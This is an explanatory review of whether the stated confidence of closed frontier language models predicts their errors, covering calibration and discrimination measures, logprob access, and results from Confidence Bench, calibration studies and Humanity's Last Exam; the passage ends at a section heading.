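# Does the stated confidence of closed frontier models predict their errors?

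## Stated confidence and how it is scored against errors

Stated confidence is the certainty about an answer that a language model reports in its output. It can be a percentage, a word such as "likely", or a yes or no when the model is asked whether its answer is right. Research papers mostly call it verbalized confidence. People who use language models for legal, medical or programming work could use it to decide which answers to check. Its usefulness for this depends on how often answers with high stated confidence are wrong, and on whether wrong answers tend to get lower stated confidence than right ones.

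A model produces its confidence figure in the same way as the rest of its reply. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When a prompt asks for an answer and then a percentage, the model generates the answer and then continues with, say, "85", rather than reading the number from a separate internal gauge. The number may still carry information about the chance of error, since the model computes it from text that includes both the question and the answer. It may also depend heavily on what people usually write after a firm-sounding answer, or on the sample reply in the instructions. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), who tested 15 closed models (models whose developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access) in *Confidence Bench*, acknowledge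 that the figures may partly reflect instruction-following and the framing of the prompt.

### The request

Researchers usually put the question and the request for confidence to every model in the same fixed wording, a prompt template. For multiple-choice questions a typical one looks like this:

```
[Question]
A. [option]   B. [option]   C. [option]   D. [option]

Choose one letter. Also give the probability, from 0 to 100,
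that your choice is correct. Use this format:
{"answer": "B", "probability": 60}
```

The template in *Confidence Bench* follows this pattern and also defines the scale, on which 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. A short program called a parser then extracts the answer letter and the confidence number from the reply. Other studies ask for a word or a decimal between 0 and 1. The wording of the request can change the confidence a model states.

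On multiple-choice questions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal or unreadable reply as a random letter with 25% confidence. They argue that leaving these replies out would favor the models that refuse most often on hard questions. Open-ended questions raise a similar problem in grading. By default, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, accept an answer if it matches the reference answer or if either string contains the other. An exact-match rule would reject some of these answers. If the grader marks a correct answer wrong, the model will look overconfident in the results.

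### Why closed models leave researchers with the stated figure

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer a second signal because users can read the probabilities that the model computes while generating an answer. Programming interfaces that expose these probabilities usually give their logarithms, called logprobs. Kim and Kang combine the probabilities into a single token score by taking their geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) list five families of confidence estimate in *Calibration Is Not Enough*: token probabilities, stated confidence, a separate model trained to predict errors, the model's internal states, and agreement among repeated answers to the same question.

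Most research on closed models asks the model to state its confidence as a number, because this takes one call and works on every model that can follow an instruction. Outsiders cannot read a closed model's internal states and often cannot get its token probabilities. Repeated sampling still works, but each extra answer requires another call, and training a separate model to predict errors requires graded answers.

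It is unclear how much customers lose when a developer withholds token probabilities. Kim and Kang tested five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, kept each answer fixed, and measured its token score after different preceding texts. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The token score also became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its AUROC (defined below; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. Token probabilities can therefore do better or worse than stated confidence on the same answers, depending on the preceding text. These are small models, and nobody outside the developers can repeat the comparison on a closed model that withholds its token probabilities.

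The main providers now expose less than they used to. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests must leave out the settings for token probabilities (logprobs) unless reasoning effort, which controls how much working the model generates before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so these models, which include OpenAI's most capable, return no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the setting, but with reasoning off they may fail on different questions than the versions customers use.

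Logprobs were also unreliable on earlier OpenAI models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users testing GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 could get the probability of the token the model chose. Requests for two or more alternative tokens caused server errors on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4, though one user later found that they worked on GPT-5.4. The alternatives matter for multiple-choice tests because they show how the model spread its probability over A, B, C and D.

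Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both logprob settings as ignored, and most unsupported settings cause no error. A script that requests token probabilities through this layer gets an ordinary answer without them.

Google added logprobs to Gemini, then removed them from newer models. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Users later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to reject requests for them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug or a policy and was told that 3.X models intentionally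 no longer return logprobs. Another developer noted in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface seemed to have no field for requesting them. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, and these conflict over the older Gemini 2.5 models. One user lost logprobs there too, while J_Kvt still had them on 2.5 Flash. None of the threads covers Gemini 4 Argon, which Google made generally available on October 13, 2026.

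### Early work, 2022 and 2023

Later studies build on four papers, which tested models several generations older than those now on sale. ffrench-Constant and colleagues summarize two of them, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) and *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), as showing that models can express calibrated confidence under suitable prompting. Kadavath's group measured P(True), in which the researcher presents a proposed answer, asks the model whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". They also trained small classifiers on a model's internal states to predict whether it would know an answer. These methods need access to token probabilities or internal states, which customers of the strongest closed models mostly lack.

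Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used a prompt that requests a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, which Kim and Kang still use. They found the stated probabilities better calibrated than those estimated by sampling. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, treated each model as a black box and compared prompting strategies, repeated sampling and ways of combining the samples. They found that stated confidence was often too high, though less so in more capable models, and that agreement among sampled answers was a better signal. The two papers' findings are compatible because stated confidence can be better than one alternative estimate and worse than another, while being too high in both comparisons.

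### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so a well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is the degree to which correct answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. Psychologists who study people's judgments of their own performance have long distinguished the two. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies the psychological terms to language models, calls them metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. The survey also describes "faithful" calibration, which is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its internal uncertainty. A model whose internal uncertainty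 is too low could be faithful in this sense and still be wrong far more often than its stated confidence suggests.

In the formulas below, n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the stated confidence on question i as a fraction between 0 and 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The simplest measure is the confidence gap, the mean stated confidence minus accuracy:

gap = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

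A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence, but the two can cancel when averaged across questions. Suppose a model answers 70% of history questions and 70% of arithmetic questions correctly, and states 90% confidence on every history question and 50% on every arithmetic question. With equal numbers of each, its average confidence is 70% and its gap is zero, although it is overconfident by 20 points on history and underconfident by 20 points on arithmetic.

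### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score squares each difference before averaging, so that nothing cancels:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and one given with 50% confidence adds 0.25. Guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline.

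The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability, and only then. To see why, suppose that an answer has a chance q of being right and the model outputs p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the output, so the only way to lower the average penalty is to bring p closer to q. If the true chance is 70%, an output of either 90% or 50% adds 0.04 to the average penalty. Papers often describe this property of the measure as an incentive to report honestly. However, the *Confidence Bench* template does not mention the Brier score, so the score cannot have affected the models' replies during the test.

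The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score is not quite the same as good calibration, though people often use it as shorthand for that. A model that gets a share a of its answers right, and states a as its confidence in every answer, scores a(1 − a), which is 0.16 at 80% accuracy and 0.24 at 60%. The model with 60% accuracy is perfectly calibrated and does much better than chance on four-option questions, yet it scores worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. It makes more sense to compare a model's Brier score with a(1 − a) for its own accuracy than with the guesser's score.

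### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration more directly. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, p̄ₖ is their mean confidence, and ȳₖ is the share that are right. In the history and arithmetic example, the two groups fall into different bins. Mean confidence and the share right differ by 0.2 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.2, although the gap was zero.

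ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a model can reach the best possible value without reporting the true probabilities. For example, a model might always be right on half the questions and have a 60% chance of being right on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 80%. It is perfectly calibrated in expectation if it reports 100% and 60% accordingly, but also if it reports 80% on every question. In the second case, the user can't tell which half is risky, and the Brier score worsens from 0.12 to 0.16.

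Xia and colleagues showed the same weakness in a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They drew each question's difficulty at random, so that the probability of a right answer was spread evenly between 0 and 1. An estimator that always output 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00. Its Brier score was 0.25, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

ECE also depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall. Some researchers use a statistical kernel to smooth over the edges. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculated ECE both ways, the score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 0.086 with ten bins to 0.115 with smoothing, while the score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.069 to 0.059. In Kim and Kang's comparisons of stated and token confidence on open-weight models, switching ECE methods changed the result by only 0.005 to 0.027. Still, a 0.02 gap in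 ECE between two providers is not a sound basis for a purchasing decision.

### AUROC

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The name comes from a plot of true against false alarms at every possible threshold, but there is a simpler way to compute it. Pair every right answer with every wrong answer and count how often the right one has the higher confidence:

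AUROC = (1 / (n₊n₋)) Σ s(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of a right answer i and a wrong answer j, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. The value s is 1 if pᵢ is greater than pⱼ, ½ if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. The half points matter for stated confidence because a model that gives nearly every answer 95% confidence produces many ties, which pull its score towards 0.5.

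AUROC depends only on the order of the stated confidences. Halving every percentage would not change it, so it cannot detect overconfidence. It also becomes less reliable as models improve. If a model gets 95% of 200 questions right, there are only ten wrong answers to compare with the right ones, and a change in two or three of them can move the result noticeably.

Stated confidence can have a high AUROC without reflecting any check of the answer. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator that used only the difficulty of each question reached 0.83. This may be good enough for a customer deciding which answers to check, since most errors are on hard questions, but it does not help in choosing between two different answers to the same question. For the same reason, a test that combines very easy and very hard questions will tend to give a higher AUROC than one of uniform difficulty.

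Liu and colleagues describe the M-ratio, a measure from psychology meant to take task performance out of the comparison. It divides the sensitivity of a person's confidence ratings by that person's sensitivity on the task. A value of 1 means the ratings capture all the information available from the evidence behind the answers, and a lower value means some of it is lost. The M-ratio usually requires constrained response formats or outside judgments of correctness, so AUROC remains more practical for open-ended replies.

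### Two models with the same accuracy

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives 80% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 99% for each right answer and 90% for each wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 80 right answers | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence on the 20 wrong answers | 80% | 90% |
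| Confidence gap | 0 | 0.172 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.172 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.162 |

Model B's mean confidence is 97.2% and its accuracy is 80%, which gives the gap of 0.172. Its ECE is also 0.172 if the top bin covers 90% and above, because all 100 answers then fall in that bin. If the software puts 90% in the bin below, the ECE rises to 0.188. Models often output round numbers, so the treatment of bin edges can affect ECE in practice.

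By the Brier score the models are practically tied, and a little algebra shows why. If one groups together the answers that share the same stated figure, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier = (calibration error) − (separation) + a(1 − a)

Calibration error is the average squared distance between each group's stated confidence and its share of right answers. Separation is the average squared distance between each group's share of right answers and the overall accuracy a. Model A has no calibration error and no separation, so its Brier score is 0.160. Model B has a calibration error of about 0.162, almost all of it from the 20 wrong answers at 90%, and a separation of 0.160. B's separation almost exactly offsets its calibration error, so the two models have nearly the same Brier score, even though only B's stated confidence identifies the errors and A's is the only one that works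 as a probability.

The difference matters when someone acts on the numbers. Suppose a human check costs $5 per answer and an uncaught error costs $40. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above one in eight, or when confidence is below 87.5%. With Model A, a user who takes the figures at face value spends $500 checking all 100 answers, which is sensible given those figures because checking nothing would cost $800 in errors. With Model B, the same user sees no confidence figure below 90%, checks nothing and loses $800.

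Suppose the user's records of Model B's past answers show that all the errors were in answers with a stated confidence of 90%. A review threshold of 95% sends exactly those 20 answers to a person, for $100. Model A's records would not help, because all hundred answers have the same stated confidence and no threshold can separate them. To set a review threshold, the user therefore needs a model with good discrimination and enough graded answers to find where the threshold should go.

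Someone who has a single answer and no graded records needs the model to be calibrated. A person asking about a drug interaction or a filing deadline has to take "90%" at face value, but Model B's answers at 90% are always wrong. An operator who has graded records can correct the calibration afterward. Relabelling Model B's 99% as 100% and its 90% as 0% would make it both calibrated and perfectly discriminating. Relabelling can't make Model A discriminating, because it would turn every 80% into the same new number. Real records are never this clean, and relabelling works only to the extent that the graded questions resemble later ones. A new version of the model, or a new prompt, requires a new set of graded answers.

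## Tests of whether the stated percentage matches accuracy

*Confidence Bench* is the most direct comparison of how closely stated percentages match accuracy across providers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave the same 200 four-choice questions, in the same template, to 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered every question three times. All 15 models are older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

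The first author wrote the questions without help from a language model, and the group keeps them private to keep them out of training data. There are 50 of each kind. One of the spatial questions asks where a marble is after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. The mathematics questions need several exact steps. The word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The unknowable questions ask for facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

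### Fifteen closed models on one set of questions

The table gives the average over the three runs. The "flat" score is the Brier score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy, a, on every question, which equals a(1 − a). The refusal rates are calculated from the response counts that ffrench-Constant and colleagues report.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Flat score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
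| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0% |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0% |
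| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie for the best Brier score, but Gemini answers more questions correctly. Claude's confidence figures improve on its flat score by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini, so Claude's percentages carry more information about which answers are right.

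Five models score worse than the random guesser's 0.1875, which is a hard standard for a model of middling accuracy. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still score better than they would by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question. By that second comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro does about the same, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite much worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated percentages are either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the high ones often accompany wrong answers on the spatial and word-lookup questions.

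Google therefore has a model at each end of the table. Its best and worst models differ by 0.264, while the best models from the three providers are within 0.014 of each other. Release date is also a poor predictor of score, since Flash-Lite is one of the newer models tested. Anthropic's models did improve with each release, with Opus going from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103, and Opus scored better than Sonnet at each release. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the larger model does better in every family, but GPT-5 at low reasoning effort scored worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano.

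Small differences in the table mean little. The reported standard deviations, between 0.001 and 0.021, measure how much a model's score varied between runs on the same 200 questions, not how much it would change with a different set. A single wrong answer at 95% confidence, repeated in all three runs, adds about 0.0045 to a model's Brier score, so three such answers would add nearly as much as the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Standard.

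On the unknowable questions, the stronger models were underconfident: they mostly stated 25% but were right far more often than one time in four. The template may be partly responsible, since it defines 25 as a random guess and so gives the model a number to copy when it treats a question as a guess. Some of the four options may also be more plausible than others, even when the fact is unknowable. If most kiosks in a city are green, for example, green is a better guess than purple. This kind of underconfidence does little harm, because a customer would check an answer given at 25% anyway.

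The human tester, an outside volunteer, had internet access and exactly one minute per question. The tester's Brier score of 0.105 was about the same as those of the two best models, despite lower accuracy, and the tester's ECE of 0.053 was the best in the study. The tester also improved on the flat score by more than any model did. The tester got 92% of the spatial questions right but only 28% of the unknowable ones. A person who has just searched for an answer without finding it has good reason to state low confidence. One volunteer in one session can't show how people in general would do.

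### How refusals count

ffrench-Constant and colleagues score each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which gives an average penalty of 0.1875. Most refusals came on the word-lookup questions, where OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models often declined to reproduce text from copyrighted books. Anthropic's models and the Gemini 3.1 models almost never refused.

Under this rule, a model that accurately states its chance of being right has a higher expected penalty than one that refuses whenever that chance is between 25% and 75%. At 50%, for example, the expected penalty is 0.25. Many models' accuracy on word lookup probably falls in this range, as did that of the human tester, who got 56% of these questions right. A model with that accuracy that states 90% each time would have an expected penalty of 0.362, almost twice the penalty for refusing. But a model that has memorized the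 passage and declines to quote it would have scored nearly perfectly by quoting it.

So a provider's copyright policy can raise or lower its calibration score, depending on how its models would have done if they had answered. The group's argument for counting refusals makes sense when they reflect uncertainty, but less sense when they are made on legal grounds, because a legal refusal doesn't indicate whether the model could have answered correctly. A customer whose questions don't involve copyrighted text would learn more from the scores on answered questions alone.

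Whether refusals are counted changes the score only modestly, even for GPT-5 Nano, which refused most. The results table counts only non-refused responses, so the published averages may not include refusals. If they do, dropping the refusals would lower Nano's score from 0.133 to about 0.121. If they do not, adding them would raise it to about 0.143. For GPT-5 Standard, the change would be about 0.003 either way.

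### Hard tests and easy tests

All of these scores come from one mix of questions, and a different mix can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on six question sets, with a preregistered analysis plan. Seven are closed (Claude Haiku 3, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro), and four are open-weight (two from DeepSeek and two Llama models from Meta). For multiple-choice questions, the models were asked for brief reasoning, an answer, and a probability for each option.

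Over all the question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points on average. This gap varied widely between tests. The next table shows it in percentage points for four of the closed models, calculated from the accuracy and confidence that Michael and colleagues report.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
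|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | −16 | −14 | −22 | −6 |
| SciQ (science trivia) | −5 | −5 | −15 | −2 |
| BoolQ (true or false trivia) | +8 | +8 | −3 | +14 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | +26 | +50 | −15 | +1 |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | +44 | +24 | +2 | +8 |

Psychologists have long observed that people are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern. It got 99% of the reading questions right and stated 83% confidence on average. On the logic puzzles, it got 45% right and stated 71%. Its accuracy was 54 points lower on the puzzles, but its stated confidence was only 12 points lower.

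A test that is hard for one model can be easy for another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both solved 97% of the logic puzzles, which left them little room for overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most overconfident of the four models on BoolQ, but its stated confidence almost perfectly matched its accuracy on the logic puzzles, where GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points. The overall finding of overconfidence does not apply to o3, which was underconfident on four of the five tests in the table.

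Unlike in the other tests, in HaluEval the model estimates how likely it is that answers supplied by the researchers are correct, and the prompt presents each answer as the model's own earlier work. About half of these answers are false. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% on average, so it must have rated most of the false answers as likely to be correct. The 52% accuracy is the share of supplied answers that are true, and does not measure how well the models can answer questions themselves.

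Unlike *Confidence Bench*, Michael and colleagues dropped unreadable replies. They also dropped 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "maybe", and kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form. This meant that all the models were compared on the same questions, but it left only 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. If the models tended to break the required format on the hardest puzzles, the results from the remaining ones understate how overconfident the models are.

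### How much of the effect is statistical

The dependence on the test is partly arithmetic. Stated confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a model with 99% accuracy can be overconfident by at most one percentage point but underconfident by up to 99. At 1% accuracy the limits are reversed. Errors in the stated figures therefore tend to appear as underconfidence on very easy tests and overconfidence on very hard ones.

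Regression to the mean, which Michael and colleagues regard as the simplest explanation, also contributes. Suppose a model can only partly tell how hard a question is, so its stated confidence changes by 4 points for every 10-point change in its accuracy between tests. Suppose also that it has no general bias, and states 80% on a test where it gets 80% right. It will then state 86% on a test where it gets 95% right, which is 9 points too low, and 68% on a test where it gets 50% right, which is 18 points too high.

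This model may be making the best use of what it can detect, because the best estimate from a noisy signal lies closer to the average than the signal does. Over a large pool of mixed questions, the model could be right on 86% of the answers it gives with 86% confidence, and so be perfectly calibrated. It would still look overconfident on any group of questions chosen for being hard.

The way researchers choose the hard questions can also create the effect. If they label the questions a model got wrong as hard, the model will look overconfident on them even if it is well calibrated. Some of the answers it gives with 80% confidence will be wrong, and those are the ones that end up in the hard group.

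To get around these problems, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that gives a model an American's sex and an age the person has reached, and asks for the likely age at death. The model must also state how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the true probability from official US life tables, so they can compare it with the model's stated figure. They can also make the question harder by narrowing the range, without looking at which answers turned out wrong.

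The effect was still there. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For a range of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The prompt gives the range, which indicates how hard each question is, so a noisy impression of difficulty is a less convincing explanation here than on a logic puzzle.

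Michael and colleagues also estimated how much each model's overconfidence grows with difficulty. A coefficient of 1 means that stated confidence does not change with difficulty, so each point of lost accuracy adds a point of overconfidence. The coefficient was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.604 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.327 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.189 for o3 and 0.092 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models answered the same questions with about the same success, so these coefficients should be much closer together if the effect came only from the test's design.

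The low values for the newer models may partly reflect memorization, since life tables are public and a model that has memorized them can calculate the right probability. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the replies for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and 50% of o3's, but in only 0.3% of its own. Among replies with no such evidence, the hard-easy effect remained, and o3's coefficient rose to 0.412, though on just 36 questions.

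The effect is probably partly an artefact and partly a real failure to use information in the prompt. Either way, if a customer's work consists mostly of hard questions, the stated confidence will be too high, and measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy on easier questions will not reveal this.

### Longer reasoning

Higher reasoning effort might bring stated confidence closer to actual accuracy, because the longer reasoning before the answer gives the model more evidence of its own difficulties when it states a percentage. It might also make the match worse if the reasoning mainly adds arguments for the first answer the model produced.

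*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and the open-weight DeepSeek R1. The models were mostly overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Calibration error also tended to rise as accuracy fell from one test to another, with a correlation of −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude. This would be expected if average stated confidence hardly changed between tests, which is the same problem Michael and colleagues found.

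Mei and colleagues could vary the amount of reasoning only on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. They state in the abstract that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but their detailed results are mixed. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, little changed. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. Calibration improved on average across the tests.

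Extra reasoning may help when the model can work the answer out. A model that has not stored the date of an obscure event can't derive it, and more reasoning may only make a bad guess look better supported. Mei and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers. The evidence covers only two models, both now old, so this explanation remains a hypothesis about current ones.

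In *Confidence Bench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort. It did not improve further at high effort, where it was 0.121, but the difference between standard and high is smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 76.6%, too small a change to explain the improvement from low to standard, so most of that improvement must have come from better confidence figures.

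On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Because these are different models, and some seem to have learned the life tables in training, the comparison can't show how raising a given model's reasoning effort setting would affect the correlation.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The most recent calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Models answer each question and state their confidence from 0% to 100%. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. Another model, o3-mini, compares these short answers with the reference answers. The published measure is a root-mean-square version of ECE, which squares the difference between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin, averages the squares, and takes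 the square root. This gives large differences more weight.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), who created the exam, give results for named models up to GPT-5 in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard has newer ones, as of late November 2026. AgentWiki, a much weaker source, lists accuracies for GPT-5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking, and Gemini 3 Pro that match leaderboard entries to the first decimal. The calibration errors for these three models in the table below are inferred from that match. The last column shows roughly what the error would be if the model stated 100% confidence on every question, which is 100 minus its accuracy.

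| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 96 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| GPT-5 Pro (inferred) | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking (inferred) | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (inferred) | 37.5% | 57 | 62 |
| Third place, November 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
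| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Calibration errors have fallen a lot since GPT-4o, but much of the decline follows automatically from higher accuracy. In August 2025, the top entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, whose figures match GPT-5's, had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50. That error was 25 points lower than if the model had stated 100% confidence every time. The leader in November 2026 has an error of 39, only 6 points lower than if it had always stated 100%. By this comparison, the most accurate model's stated confidence is now a less useful warning of its errors on the test than GPT-5's was.

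The models in second and third place have nearly identical accuracy, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. Models close to the best current accuracy on these questions can therefore differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their results, so a customer can't judge a model's stated confidence from its accuracy alone.

The size of these calibration errors is a weaker guide to ordinary use because the organizers accepted a question for human review only if several leading models failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. On an exam made up of only those 200 questions, its confidence would be 80% and its accuracy zero, for a calibration error of 80 percentage points. This selection effect applies fully to the models used for screening, and to later models to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

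Errors in the reference answers also make models look more overconfident, because some confident correct answers are marked wrong. According to the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, a FutureHouse investigation suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the organizers partly replicated this finding. They have since released a version that they keep correcting.

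These results differ greatly from those in *Confidence Bench*, even for the same model. GPT-5 had an ECE of about 7 points there at standard effort, compared with an error of 50 here. The two measures differ somewhat, and the effort settings may too, but neither difference is likely to explain most of the gap.

Almost no calibration figures are available for the newest models. Scale Labs lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 46.1% accuracy but does not give a calibration error. Its overview page, *Leaderboards*, put Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2% in October 2026 on Diamond, another version of the exam, also without a calibration error. No 2026 system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, is known to give a calibration error for stated confidence for the newest GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok models. Grok, from xAI, is the least documented of the four families. Neither *Confidence Bench* nor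 Michael and colleagues tested a Grok model, and Mei and colleagues could not get access to Grok 3 Beta when they ran their tests.

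## Tests of whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A user with graded records of a model's answers can correct for its overconfidence, but only if the model tends to state lower confidence when it is wrong. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* by putting 1,500 questions to 33 recent models, 18 closed and 15 open-weight, in March and April 2026. The questions come from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions. Cacioli sorted 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects into six groups and drew 250 questions from each.

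Every model got the same template and was asked for a letter from A to D, then a confidence figure from 0 ("pure guess") to 100 ("certain"), but not for reasoning. The temperature was 0, so the model picked the most probable token each time instead of sampling. A pure guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so labeling it 0 would distort a measure of calibration, but Cacioli relies on AUROC, which depends only on the order of the figures.

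### Scores by model and family

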